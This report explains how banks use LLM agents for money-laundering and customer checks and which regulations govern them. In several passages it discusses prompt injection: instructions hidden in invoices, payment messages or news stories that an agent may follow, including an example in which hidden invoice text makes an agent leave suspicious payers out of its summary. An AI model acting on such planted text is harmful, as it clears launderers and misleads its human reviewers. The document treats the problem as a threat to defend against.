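# Using LLM agents for anti-money-laundering and customer checks when criminals try to manipulate them

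## Money-laundering controls and the work LLM agents do in them

Money laundering is making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. Most large sums pass through a bank at some point, so governments require banks to find out who their customers are, watch how money moves through their accounts and report suspicions to the authorities. In the customer checks, known as KYC ("know your customer"), a firm establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what risk it poses, both at the start of the relationship and during it.

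HSBC (2026) says it monitors nearly one billion transactions a month for signs of financial crime. Banks have long handled such volumes with fairly simple software that raises flags and large teams of analysts who read the documents, search the news and write up the results. Since 2025, several banks have begun to give parts of the analysts' work to agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Much of what these agents read comes from the people under review, some of whom want the check to fail.

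### One customer, from application to report

Suppose a company called Brackwater Engines, which sells reconditioned ship engines, applies for an account at an American bank. The bank first checks identity, so Brackwater sends its certificate of incorporation and a copy of its director's passport. The bank compares the certificate with the official company register, and the passport photograph with a live picture of the director. It also needs the company's tax number. US banks may now get this number from a third party instead of the customer, under a recent order listed in slides from UNC School of Law (2026).

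Next come the beneficial owners, meaning the human beings who ultimately own or control the company. Brackwater's director holds 40% of the shares and a foreign holding company holds the other 60%. That holding company belongs in equal halves to a married couple, so each spouse owns half of 60%, or 30%, of Brackwater. A common threshold for checking an owner is 25%. The bank therefore has three people to identify, and two of them appear nowhere on Brackwater's own share register. (US agencies have relaxed the duty to repeat this exercise at each new account, according to the same slides.)

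The wife turns out to be the sister of a deputy transport minister abroad. This makes her a politically exposed person (PEP), a label banks apply to holders of prominent public office and their close relatives and associates. Being a PEP doesn't imply wrongdoing, but officials who award contracts have more opportunities than most people to take bribes, and relatives can easily hold the money for them. The bank therefore applies enhanced due diligence, a deeper set of checks for higher-risk customers. It asks how the couple acquired their fortune (their "source of wealth") and requests tax returns, sale contracts or company accounts as evidence.

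Sanctions screening compares every name in the file with lists of people, companies and countries that governments forbid banks to deal with. Names can be spelled in many ways, so the software looks for near matches, most of which are false. Here the director's name resembles that of a listed arms broker with a different year of birth. An analyst has to establish that they are two different people and record why. Searches for adverse media, meaning public reports that link a person or company to crime, corruption or other relevant misconduct, also produce uncertain matches. In this case, a search finds an old regional newspaper story about customs fraud at a firm with nearly the same name as Brackwater. With no date of birth to compare, the analyst has to use the details of the story to judge whether it is the same firm.

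The bank rates Brackwater high-risk and opens the account, noting that the company expects to receive about $200,000 a month. From then on, transaction monitoring software compares the account's activity with known patterns of crime and with the customer's expected behaviour. In the eighth month, $1.9 million arrives from eleven companies with no visible connection to shipping, and most of it leaves for a single foreign account within a day. The system raises an alert, which someone must investigate and then close or escalate. An investigator goes through the payment history, looks up the eleven companies and asks Brackwater for invoices. If the answers do not remove the suspicion, the bank files a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to the authorities consisting mainly of a written narrative of who did what and why it looks wrong.

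The bank may not tell Brackwater that it has filed a report. Telling the customer is called "tipping off", and the law forbids it because a launderer who knows of a report can move the money and destroy the records. The bank can still ask for invoices or close the account, but no letter, call or chatbot reply may reveal the report. An agent that both reads the investigation file and drafts messages to the customer creates a new risk of tipping off.

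### What an agent does that older software does not

The alert on Brackwater could have come from a rule, such as one that fires whenever most of a large deposit leaves within 24 hours. It could also have come from a statistical model, which learns from past cases to turn an account's features into a risk score. Banks have used both for years; Standard Chartered's *Balancing risk and reward* describes the bank's use of machine-learning models in name and transaction screening. These tools are good at raising flags, but they cannot read an invoice and explain why the goods on it do not fit the paying company's business.

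An agent, as the term applies here, is a large language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools such as search, databases and case systems. It works in a loop:

1. The surrounding software gives the model the bank's instructions and the alert.
2. The model replies with a request for a tool, say a query for the account's last twelve months of payments.
3. The software runs the query and adds the result to the text in front of the model.
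4. The model reads the whole text again and either requests another tool or writes a conclusion with its reasons.

The agent chooses the order of its queries as it works. On Brackwater's alert, for example, it might notice that the invoices describe engine parts while the paying companies sell clothing, and then decide to look up who owns those companies.

Marco Argenti, chief information officer of Goldman Sachs, made the business case in American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*. He said rules already handle most of the work, and people spend their days on exceptions, such as an identity card about to expire or a discrepancy between two forms. If 1% of cases fall outside the rules, a bank with 100 million transactions a day has a million exceptions a day. Goldman built its onboarding agents to handle these exceptions. They review documents, extract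 the names of people and companies, and work out whether to ask for another document. They also recognise when a spouse's stake calls for a separate check, as it does for Brackwater's married owners.

Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told American Banker that many outputs in trade accounting are easy to verify by program, because an extracted amount can be compared with the ledger. Some know-your-customer (KYC) outputs, such as a 30% ownership stake, are similarly easy to check. But it takes judgement to decide whether a firm named in a newspaper is the same firm as the one in the customer file, and there is no ledger to check that decision against.

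### Where the people under review can reach the agent

Attacker-controlled input is anything the agent reads that the person under review, or an accomplice, can write or influence. False information, such as a forged invoice, can mislead an agent much as it would mislead an analyst. Prompt injection is specific to language models and involves placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. An analyst who found a sentence addressed to the bank's software in a customer's bank statement would become suspicious, but a model receives the bank's instructions and the statement as parts of one text. Developers train models to give the bank's instructions priority, which makes this more likely but doesn't enforce it the way a database permission enforces limits on access.

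| Item in Brackwater's file | Who can write or influence it | What can enter there |
|---|---|---|
| Application, passport copy, invoices, replies to questions | The customer, directly | False facts and injected instructions |
| Company register entries | The company, where the register publishes what companies file | Mainly false facts; instructions in free-text fields |
| News stories and websites | Anyone who publishes; the customer can pay for favourable coverage | False facts and injected instructions |
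| Sanctions lists | Governments only | Neither, though the customer chooses how to spell the name the bank compares |
| Payment messages | Whoever sends the payment, including accomplices | False purposes and injected instructions |
| The bank's earlier case notes | Staff and other agents | Either, if the notes copy text from the sources above |

Payment messages and case notes are the easiest of these to overlook because they reach the agent from the bank's own systems and look like internal data.

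Argenti rejects the idea that agents will be easier to fool than people. He told American Banker that tricking staff has always been the most effective method for fraudsters, and that a reviewer's instincts are weaker after lunch or at the end of a shift. These are good reasons not to treat the human process as a safe baseline. But analysts make different mistakes from one another, while every copy of an agent has the same weaknesses, so a document that gets past it once will probably get past it again, and an organised group can reuse what worked. Argenti also expects the same staff to handle five to ten times as many cases. If they do so in the same hours, each case gets a fifth to a tenth of the human attention it had before, and Argenti relies on that attention to catch the agent's mistakes.

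### Who answers for the agent

Model risk is the risk of loss or harm when a bank relies on a model that is wrong, or uses a sound model for a job it does not suit. Banks test, approve, monitor and control their models to limit this risk, a practice called model risk management. Supervisors publish rules and guidance on it. A bank that buys a model from a supplier is still responsible for managing the model's risk.

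The bank divides responsibility among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The first is the business, which includes the relationship manager who wants Brackwater as a customer and the operations staff who run the agent. They own the risk and answer for the daily results. The second is the independent risk and compliance staff, who write the policies and challenge the business's decisions. They also carry out validation, in which people independent of a system's developers test whether it is fit for its intended use. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the first two groups did their work and reports to the board.

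Agents can disrupt this arrangement because alert investigators often work in the compliance department. If they use an investigation agent, compliance can't also assess it independently, so the bank needs a separate validation team with no stake in how many alerts the agent processes.

### What banks have in use

Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise skepticism about claims of AI adoption because the industry has no clear definition and no way to measure the return. Banks' own statements support this. Bank of Singapore (2025), OCBC's private-banking arm, defines agentic AI as systems that start tasks independently and keep improving through memory and learning, but the tool it was announcing starts once a relationship manager has gathered and uploaded the documents.

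The Source of Wealth Assistant is nevertheless one of the best-documented tools in use. It reads the financial statements, tax notices, property valuations and payslips documenting a client's wealth, compares the client's figures with benchmarks for salaries and company revenue, and drafts the source-of-wealth report. The relationship manager corrects the draft, and an internal review team then assesses it. The bank says a report now takes one hour, down from ten days. The benchmarks help with security as well as speed because they are evidence the client did not write. OCBC's *Driving customer centricity through AI, Digital and Data* describes the change as a move from AI as an assistant to AI that carries out tasks "within governed boundaries".

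In July 2026 OCBC (2026) presented a broader platform, HELIOS, which private bankers in Singapore, Hong Kong and Dubai were already using. It collects and assesses information on wealthy prospects before a banker approaches them, and the bank reports that accounts can open in 15 business days, compared with an industry median of about six weeks. Bankers and review teams still make the final judgement. The compliance department also uses HELIOS to pass sales leads to the bankers, and the department's head speaks of "originating opportunities". This is hard to reconcile with the three layers of responsibility, because a compliance officer who proposed a customer is less free to object to that customer later.

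In the United States, First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO) uses agents to research alerts. *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, a case study by the bank's supplier, Nasdaq Verafin, describes one agent for enhanced due diligence and one for sanctions alerts, and claims that the time spent on both tasks fell by 50%. Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, attributes the same figure to the bank itself. The figure does not measure whether investigators still catch as much as before. At Citigroup, a document-processing system has cut the review before a US account opening in one division by an hour, to 15 minutes, according to Bautzer (2026) in *Citigroup says AI helps speed account openings and systems upgrades*. The bank does not call that system an agent. The chief executive of Pinnacle Financial Partners told S&P Global (2026) that the bank uses AI in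 anti-money-laundering work, but the remark does not specify how much the software does alone.

Other large names were still building or testing when they spoke:

- Goldman Sachs was "in the early stages" with its agents and gave no launch date, according to OODA Loop's *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic's AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles*, which summarises a CNBC report of February 2026.
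- Standard Chartered was running pilots. Its technology and operations chief saw no case for "agents operating on their own", in FutureCIO's *StanChart COO* (2026).
- BMO and Amalgamated Bank were developing an alert-investigation agent with the technology supplier FIS (2026), which planned general release for the second half of 2026. The promise to shorten investigations "from days to minutes" is the supplier's.
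- HSBC announced that it would build agents for financial crime work and expects to intervene twice as fast when it detects a risk.
- JP Morgan had set an end-of-April target for an onboarding system in which agents direct the whole workflow, according to WatersTechnology's *How banks are utilizing new AI forms in their KYC process*. It expected a process of up to five days to take less than a minute.

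Most of the deployments that banks describe in any detail are drafting and research help with a human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person approves an output or action before it takes effect. None of these banks describes an agent that accepts a customer or closes an alert without that approval. JP Morgan's target of finishing the process in under a minute comes closest, because it leaves a reviewer almost no time. In *Scaling agentic AI in financial compliance*, the consultancy KPMG says that AI already fills in 50 to 70% of the text of suspicious activity report narratives in some uses, but that regulators will not accept AI making the final decision on a case.

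The clearest claim that agents make decisions without human review comes from SymphonyAI, a software vendor. It reports a proof of concept in which its agents dismissed sanctions hits on their own, cut false positives by 99% and agreed with human investigators in over 98% of cases. Agreement is a weak measure here. If 1,000 hits contained five real matches, a program that dismissed all of them would agree with a perfect investigator 99.5% of the time, yet its miss rate (the share of truly suspicious cases wrongly cleared) would be 100%.

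## Which United States rules apply to the agent

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, requires every bank to run a compliance programme, whether analysts, statistical models or agents do the work. Regulators also publish supervisory guidance, which describes practices they consider sound. Guidance doesn't bind banks, but examiners, the officials who inspect banks, use it to decide what to ask. In April 2026 the federal regulators rewrote their guidance on models, and the new version doesn't cover agents.

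Three federal agencies issue this guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise state-chartered banks jointly with the states. A fourth agency, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), administers the Bank Secrecy Act.

### What the agencies asked for until April 2026

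For fifteen years the standard text was *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued jointly in 2011. It applied to any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Developers had to start with a clear statement of the model's purpose, check that the data suited it, and test whether the model was accurate and stable. They also had to document the model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked and what its limits were.

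Validation meant examining a model's design and the evidence for it ("conceptual soundness"), checking that the model still worked as products and customers changed ("ongoing monitoring"), and comparing its outputs with what happened ("outcomes analysis"). People with no stake in the result had to do this work or review it critically, and the bank had to review each model at least once a year. The board and senior managers set the approach for the whole bank, staff kept an inventory of models, and internal audit assessed whether the arrangement worked.

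Ten years later the agencies explained how this applied to anti-money-laundering systems, in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021). They left each bank to decide whether a given system was a model, and said that a simple tool that flags payments above a set value probably wasn't. Either way, the bank had to manage the risk soundly. The agencies also accepted that outcomes analysis is harder here, because a bank that files a suspicious activity report may never learn whether the customer was laundering money, whereas a lender eventually sees which borrowers default. They allowed banks to make smaller changes without validating the whole model again, so that monitoring could keep up with criminals.

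On 17 April 2026 the agencies withdrew both documents. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13, replaced them.

### The 2026 guidance and its exclusion of agents

The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the three parts of validation and the idea of "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. It drops most of the specific instructions. The comparison by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), supports most of the contrasts below.

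| Matter | 2011 guidance and 2021 statement | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates | Only a "complex" one; simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them fall outside |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |
| Size of bank | All sizes, though the FDIC generally exempted banks under $1 billion | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
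| Review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Board | Sets the approach and reviews policies annually | Clear roles and accountability, with no specific board duties |
| Suppliers' models | Evidence from the supplier, validation and a contingency plan | Understanding, validation and monitoring, with no explicit call for a contingency plan |

The $30 billion figure indicates which banks the guidance is most relevant to, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely on many complex models or do business outside ordinary community banking.

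The agencies state that failure to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) limits this to non-compliance "alone", and a footnote to the guidance explains that supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. A bank can therefore choose its own methods, but it can't defend a broken monitoring system by saying the guidance was optional.

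The agencies also use a footnote to exclude generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that, for any tool the document does not cover, a bank's existing practices "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls". So the bank still has to control its agent, using controls it chooses itself.

The agencies also narrowed the meaning of model risk from adverse consequences in general, which in 2011 included damage to a bank's reputation, to adverse financial consequences. The narrower definition fits lending models well but money-laundering controls less well, because a missed launderer harms other people first and may cost the bank nothing unless the authorities find out. The agencies partly make up for this by treating models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as generally riskier than others.

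### One alert, three tools

Suppose Brackwater's bank is a national bank with $60 billion in assets. When the $1.9 million arrives and leaves within a day, a fixed rule triggers an alert and a statistical model gives the account a high score. An agent then reads the alert, the invoices and the payment messages, and recommends that the investigator either close or escalate the case.

Under the 2026 definition, the statistical model counts as a model but the fixed rule does not. The statistical model is important because it covers every account and helps the bank meet a legal duty. The bank would normally validate it before first use and monitor it afterwards. The guidance does not cover the agent, although the agent's recommendation may determine what happens to the alert.

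Suppose that 100 accounts are truly suspicious and the statistical model raises alerts on 90 of them. The agent wrongly recommends closing 18 of those alerts, and a busy investigator approves each recommendation. The bank has now missed 28 accounts, 10 because of the model and 18 because of the agent's recommendations. If it validates only the model, which is the tool that the guidance covers, it will report a miss rate of 10% instead of 28%.

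The agent's mistakes can also damage the statistical model. The bank's records now list those 18 accounts as innocent, and if the bank retrains the model on those records, the model will learn to give similar accounts lower scores. The guidance does let the model's validator check for this. The agencies treat data quality as part of testing a model, so the validator can ask who labelled the past cases and how often the agent's labels were wrong.

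The exclusion matters more when criminals try to manipulate the bank's tools, because the agencies give no specific advice on the agent, which is the most exposed of the three tools to the customer's words. Brackwater can influence the statistical model only through the way it moves money and the facts it gives the bank. It can influence the agent in those ways and also through the wording of an invoice or a payment message.

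Whether a tool is in scope depends on its technology, whatever job it does. A language model that scores each alert from 1 to 100 is still generative AI, so it is out of scope even though its output is a number. If an agent calls a conventional statistical model as one of its tools, that model remains in scope. A bank should therefore list the components separately in its inventory, because a single entry for "alert investigation system" will make it hard to show which parts the bank validated and why.

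### What the OCC's examiners may ask

OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54 of 4 November, addresses the excluded tools. It announces a framework to help the agency's examiners evaluate banks' use of what the OCC now calls super intelligence, or SI, a term from an executive order of autumn 2026. The OCC defines SI as the technologies that US law already called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term does not mean AI that outperforms people, so a bank's ordinary document-reading agent counts as SI.

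The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Two components, human controls and cybersecurity, each appear under two pillars. The questions in the last column of the table below apply the pillars to Brackwater's alert and are not the OCC's wording.

| Pillar | Components | A question about the alert agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Can the agent close an alert, or only recommend closing it? |
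| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What follows if it clears a launderer, and can the bank undo that? |
| Control | Human controls (approving or watching the agent's actions); cybersecurity; privacy; data governance; compliance; model risk management | Which records and tools can it reach while it reads a customer's documents? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who sees the miss rate, and who can suspend the agent? |
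| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Can analysts take over if the bank switches the agent off? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Can the bank show what the agent had read when it recommended closure? |

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's account of the framework's components, examiners may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of the "attack surface", the places where an attacker can get at a system. Monitoring may need to catch rare events that could cause serious harm as well as track average performance. That matters for alerts, where a good average can hide a high miss rate. A person who only watches the agent must also have the authority and the practical ability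 to step in, which someone who watches thousands of closures a day may not have.

The framework ends with an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Under the OCC's principle, controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. A bank may base its classification on those consequences, on how much authority the system has to act, and on how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, and in the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

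On this reasoning, the same language model could belong in different tiers within one bank. An error has limited consequences if the model drafts a summary that an investigator checks against the original records, and larger ones if the model closes alerts. Morrison Foerster also lists reversibility among the factors. Closing an alert is only partly reversible, because staff can reopen the file at any time but can't recall money that left for a foreign account months earlier.

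The OCC says the framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC also does not expect banks to use the document to assess themselves. Examiners should ask how SI adds to the operational, compliance and other risks that a bank already manages, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk.

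The disclaimer is probably legally accurate, but an examiner who has read the framework is likely to ask about permissions, testing and the power to suspend an agent, and a bank that has never considered these will have poor answers. The framework also includes model risk management as one of its sixteen components. According to Morrison Foerster, some model risk management principles may be "instructive" for these systems, with adjustments for outputs that vary between runs and for models that a supplier keeps updating. The agencies excluded agents from the guidance in April, but seven months later the OCC was pointing its examiners to some of the same principles.

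### What state examiners may ask

The OCC's framework is for examiners of national banks and the other institutions the OCC supervises. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026 the state agencies' umbrella group published questions about AI that state examiners may use, with a list of documents to request and a set of risk tiers.

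Most US banks are small, so many state-chartered banks fall below the $30 billion threshold and have little reason to follow SR 26-2. The state questions may be the most specific official material on AI that these banks encounter in an examination. These banks are more likely to buy a finished agent than to build one, so they should ask the supplier these questions before signing a contract.

### The duties that still bind

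Regulations under the Bank Secrecy Act require each bank to have a reasonably designed compliance programme that includes internal controls, independent testing, a responsible compliance officer and staff training. In their 2021 statement, the agencies described the systems that banks use to identify, research and report unusual activity as "critical internal controls". An agent that researches alerts is part of such a system, and the bank must be able to show that the system is reasonably designed, whether or not anyone classifies it as a model.

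Independent testing overlaps with model validation, but validators check whether a particular tool suits its purpose, while independent testers check whether the whole programme works, including the people. Testers might find that an agent's recommendations are good but that investigators approve them in ten seconds without opening the file. In a 2021 statement, the agencies allowed a bank to use evidence from one exercise in the other and did not require duplicate work. That statement is no longer in effect, but regulation still requires independent testing.

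Mondaq's *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance*, a commentary on the 2021 statement, explains that a regulator could easily conclude that a bank breaks the law by running automated monitoring without proper review, testing and validation, because the law requires reasonably designed systems. This reasoning depends on the law rather than the guidance, so it still holds. It applies at least as strongly to an agent that helps decide which alerts the bank drops.

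New York goes further in Part 504 of its financial regulator's rules, which covers banks that the state charters and branches of foreign banks that it licenses. These institutions must test their transaction monitoring from end to end, before and after it goes live. They also need written protocols for how they investigate alerts, which areas of the bank and which individuals decide on each one, and how they document the decision. An agent is not an individual, so a bank that lets one close alerts without making a named person responsible for the decision would have trouble meeting that requirement.

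Each year the board or a senior officer must also certify to the New York regulator that the bank complies with Part 504. The signer needs evidence about every tool used between the alert and the decision. Evalueserve's *SR 21-8*, a supplier's commentary, described the 2021 statement as a way to avoid duplicate work between Part 504 and SR 11-7. Now that SR 11-7 is gone, Part 504 is the more demanding of the two for the banks it covers, and it has no exception for generative AI.

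The law places all of these duties on the bank, even when it buys the agent from a supplier. In 2021 the agencies advised that a bank using another company's model should understand how the model works, check that it performs as expected, and plan for its failure or withdrawal. The 2026 guidance dropped the explicit call for a contingency plan, but a bank whose agent handles most of its alerts still needs one because alerts keep arriving when the supplier's service stops.

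Agents often have two suppliers, one that sells the investigation product and another that develops the language model inside it. The model developer can change the model without any action by the bank, and the bank's earlier test results may then no longer apply. The bank should require notice of such changes in its contract. The agencies' separate 2023 guidance on third-party relationships is useful for drafting these terms, and it is not on the list of withdrawn documents in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

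### Changes that FinCEN has proposed

FinCEN proposed rewriting the programme requirements in the Federal Register in April 2026, and the OCC, the FDIC and the credit union regulator proposed matching rules. The comment period closed on 9 June, according to BDO, an accounting firm. The Federal Reserve issued its own matching proposal in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described all of these as proposals in late October, so the existing duties continue to apply.

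The draft rule separates establishing a programme for anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism (AML/CFT) from maintaining it. According to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*, a bank would have to design a programme that meets the requirements and then implement it "in all material respects". Independent testing would still be required, and according to K2 Integrity's *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule*, either the bank's own staff or an outside party could do it. The compliance officer would have to be in the United States.

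FinCEN's proposal would require testing to rest on objective criteria, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. FinCEN also wants to stop auditors and examiners from replacing a bank's reasonable risk-based decisions with their own subjective judgement, according to its announcement in Compliance Alliance's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs*. Both changes would favour banks that decide in advance what counts as good performance. For example, a bank could set a maximum miss rate for its agent on a collection of known cases and explain why it chose that figure. Testers could then measure the agent against it instead of relying mostly on their own judgement.

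FinCEN would also require banks to consider its national priorities in their risk assessments. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), FinCEN has warned that superficial treatment will not be enough. Banks would have to explain why a priority is or isn't important to their business. An agent can write a plausible paragraph on each priority in seconds, but that would be the kind of superficial treatment FinCEN warned against.

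The most debated change is that regulators would reserve serious enforcement action for "significant or systemic" failures and leave isolated technical defects alone. This would help a bank whose analyst mishandled one file. It would help less if the bank used an agent, because all copies of the agent share the same weaknesses, so a single defect could affect thousands of alerts and would be hard to describe as isolated.

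On 17 November 2026 FinCEN also proposed new requirements for customer due diligence, with comments due 60 days after publication, according to the FDIC (2026). In August it had permanently ended the requirement for US companies to report their beneficial owners to the government. A bank therefore can't count on a government record of a US company's owners and has to rely more on what the company tells it. An agent that works out who owns the company will have less independent evidence for catching a lie.

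In April the agencies said they would soon issue a request for information on model risk management, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request invites comments and imposes no duties. It was still only planned on 9 July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

### Whether the exclusion leaves a gap

*Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in American Banker, argues that the agencies excluded agents from their model risk guidance without saying what should replace the old expectations. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and monitors its agents and who challenges the results. The bank can choose its answers but has no official standard for judging whether they are good enough.

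Sullivan & Cromwell stress that excluded tools still come under the general expectations for risk management and governance. In their view, the agencies have exempted agents from only one document. The Bank Secrecy Act supports this reading because it has no exception for new technology.

The old guidance may not have covered these agents anyway. SR 11-7 applied to methods with quantitative output, and an alert agent mostly produces text, so a bank could have argued in 2025 that a system which writes a recommendation was not a model. According to a footnote in SR 11-7, however, more qualitative methods outside its scope should still have "a rigorous control process". The 2026 footnote is weaker and recommends only that the bank's own practices guide its choice of controls.

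The two views are mostly about different questions. A bank must control and test its agent under the general duties, but the commentary in American Banker is right that there is no official answer on how much testing is enough. The OCC's framework includes useful topics for discussing that question, but the OCC declined to make them a standard.

The lack of a standard affects supervisors as well as banks. Under the OCC's rule on the status of guidance, examiners may not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance, but they may cite guidance as an example of sound practice. An examiner can therefore cite SR 26-2 when asking why a bank skipped validation of a statistical model. The agencies have no equivalent text for agents, so the examiner has to connect any criticism to the Bank Secrecy Act or to an unsafe practice. That is easiest after the agent has wrongly closed alerts, when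 the money has already moved and supervision can do less good.

A bank can close much of this gap by voluntarily applying the 2026 principles to its agent, even though they don't cover it. For the $60 billion bank, this means writing down what the agent may do, having independent people test the whole path from alert to decision, and measuring that path's miss rate. If the bank also has to certify under Part 504, it will need most of this evidence anyway.

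## Which rules apply in the EU, the UK, Singapore and Hong Kong

From July 2027, EU money-laundering law bars banks from letting an agent decide alone whether to accept or drop a customer. The UK, Singapore and Hong Kong have no equivalent rule written for AI. Banks there rely on money-laundering law, which is binding but was not written with AI in mind, and on supervisors' AI guidance, which has less legal force.

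### The EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, will replace much of the national law based on EU directives. It will apply directly, so banks in Dublin and Milan will follow the same text. Under the version on EUR-Lex, banks must comply from 10 July 2027. National law applies until then, but a bank that buys an LLM agent now will probably still be using it on that date.

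Several of the duties affect agents without mentioning AI. Article 10 requires a bank to assess the money-laundering risks of a new business practice, including one that uses new or developing technology, and to take measures to manage them before launch. Giving customer checks to an agent is such a practice. The assessment should cover manipulation, because launderers who can steer the agent towards a favourable result have a new way to pass the checks.

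Under Article 9, an independent audit function must test the bank's controls. A bank without an audit function may use an outside expert. Article 77 requires a bank to record how it assessed a suspicion, including the information it considered, even when it decides not to report. It must keep that record for five years after the relationship ends. If an agent did the research, the bank needs to keep both what the agent read and what the agent concluded.

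Article 13 requires banks to assess the skills and honesty of employees who carry out these checks. The Regulation has no equivalent requirement for software and does not mention model validation.

### Decisions that need a person

Article 76(5) lets banks make decisions through automated processes, including AI systems, but sets conditions on the data, the human role and the customer's rights.

The system may process only data that the bank obtained under the Regulation's chapter on customer due diligence. That chapter covers ongoing monitoring, so identity documents, payment records and news searches made for the checks should qualify. Marketing data would not, and on a plain reading, neither would information that banks exchange in partnerships allowed under a different chapter. The limit also helps with security, because an agent with fewer sources reads less text that a criminal could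 have planted.

Some decisions also need "meaningful human intervention". The table applies the list in Article 76 to Brackwater Engines, assuming it banks in the EU after July 2027.

| What the agent would do | Does Article 76 require human intervention? |
|---|---|
| Accept or refuse Brackwater as a customer | Yes |
| Close Brackwater's account | Yes, because this decides whether to maintain the relationship |
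| Lower its risk rating so that fewer checks apply | Yes, because this reduces the extent of due diligence |
| Ask for one more invoice | Unclear; a routine question probably does not increase the extent of due diligence, but a new layer of checks would |
| Stop one payment from its account | Not listed; the article covers only "occasional" transactions, which customers make outside a lasting relationship |
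| Close an alert and change nothing else | Not listed |

The last row matters most for alert investigation. Dismissing an alert is probably not a decision to keep the customer, because a bank that handles thousands of alerts does not reconsider the whole relationship each time. The EU's draft guidelines on monitoring were also written on the assumption that some firms would close alerts automatically, which supports this narrower reading. That reading is less safe to rely on when an alert is serious enough that escalating it could lead the bank to close the account.

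The Regulation does not define "meaningful", but it gives the intervention's purpose as ensuring that the decision is accurate and appropriate. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary cannot do that. If hidden text in an invoice leads the agent to leave out the eleven unexplained payers, the summary will show nothing suspicious and the reviewer will approve it. The reviewer therefore needs the original records and enough time to read them.

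Finally, the customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious activity report. The exception prevents tipping off, but the bank still has to explain other decisions about the same customer. The safest design would give any agent that drafts these explanations no access to suspicious activity reports or the notes behind them.

### Tasks that a bank may not outsource

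Article 18 lets a bank outsource many of its checks if it notifies its supervisor before the work starts. The bank remains fully liable for what the service provider does and must be able to show that it understands the provider's reasons and approach. It also needs a written agreement with the provider and must check regularly that the provider follows the bank's policies. These duties extend to the provider's subcontractors.

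Six tasks must stay with the bank:

- proposing and approving the business-wide risk assessment
- approving internal policies, procedures and controls
- deciding a customer's risk profile
- deciding to take on a customer or carry out an occasional transaction
- reporting suspicions to the authorities, unless another regulated firm in the same group and the same member state does it
- approving the criteria for detecting suspicious or unusual activity

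A supplier's agent can therefore collect evidence and propose a rating for Brackwater, but the supplier can't decide the rating. The last item could cause trouble for banks that buy an alert agent. If the supplier switches its product to a new language model that treats rapid movement of money as less suspicious, the criteria have changed in practice without anyone at the bank approving the change.

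Whether an agent bought from a vendor counts as outsourcing depends on who does the work. A hosted service that reviews cases on the bank's behalf looks like outsourcing, while licensed software that the bank's staff run and control looks more like a tool. The Regulation does not make this distinction for AI. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority must issue guidelines on outsourcing by 10 July 2027, the day the Regulation starts to apply to banks.

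### What AMLA adds

That authority, AMLA, is based in Frankfurt and writes the detailed standards under the Regulation. From 2028 it will also directly supervise financial firms that operate in at least six member states and have a high risk profile, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA publishes its final report on draft ITS on cooperation* (2026).

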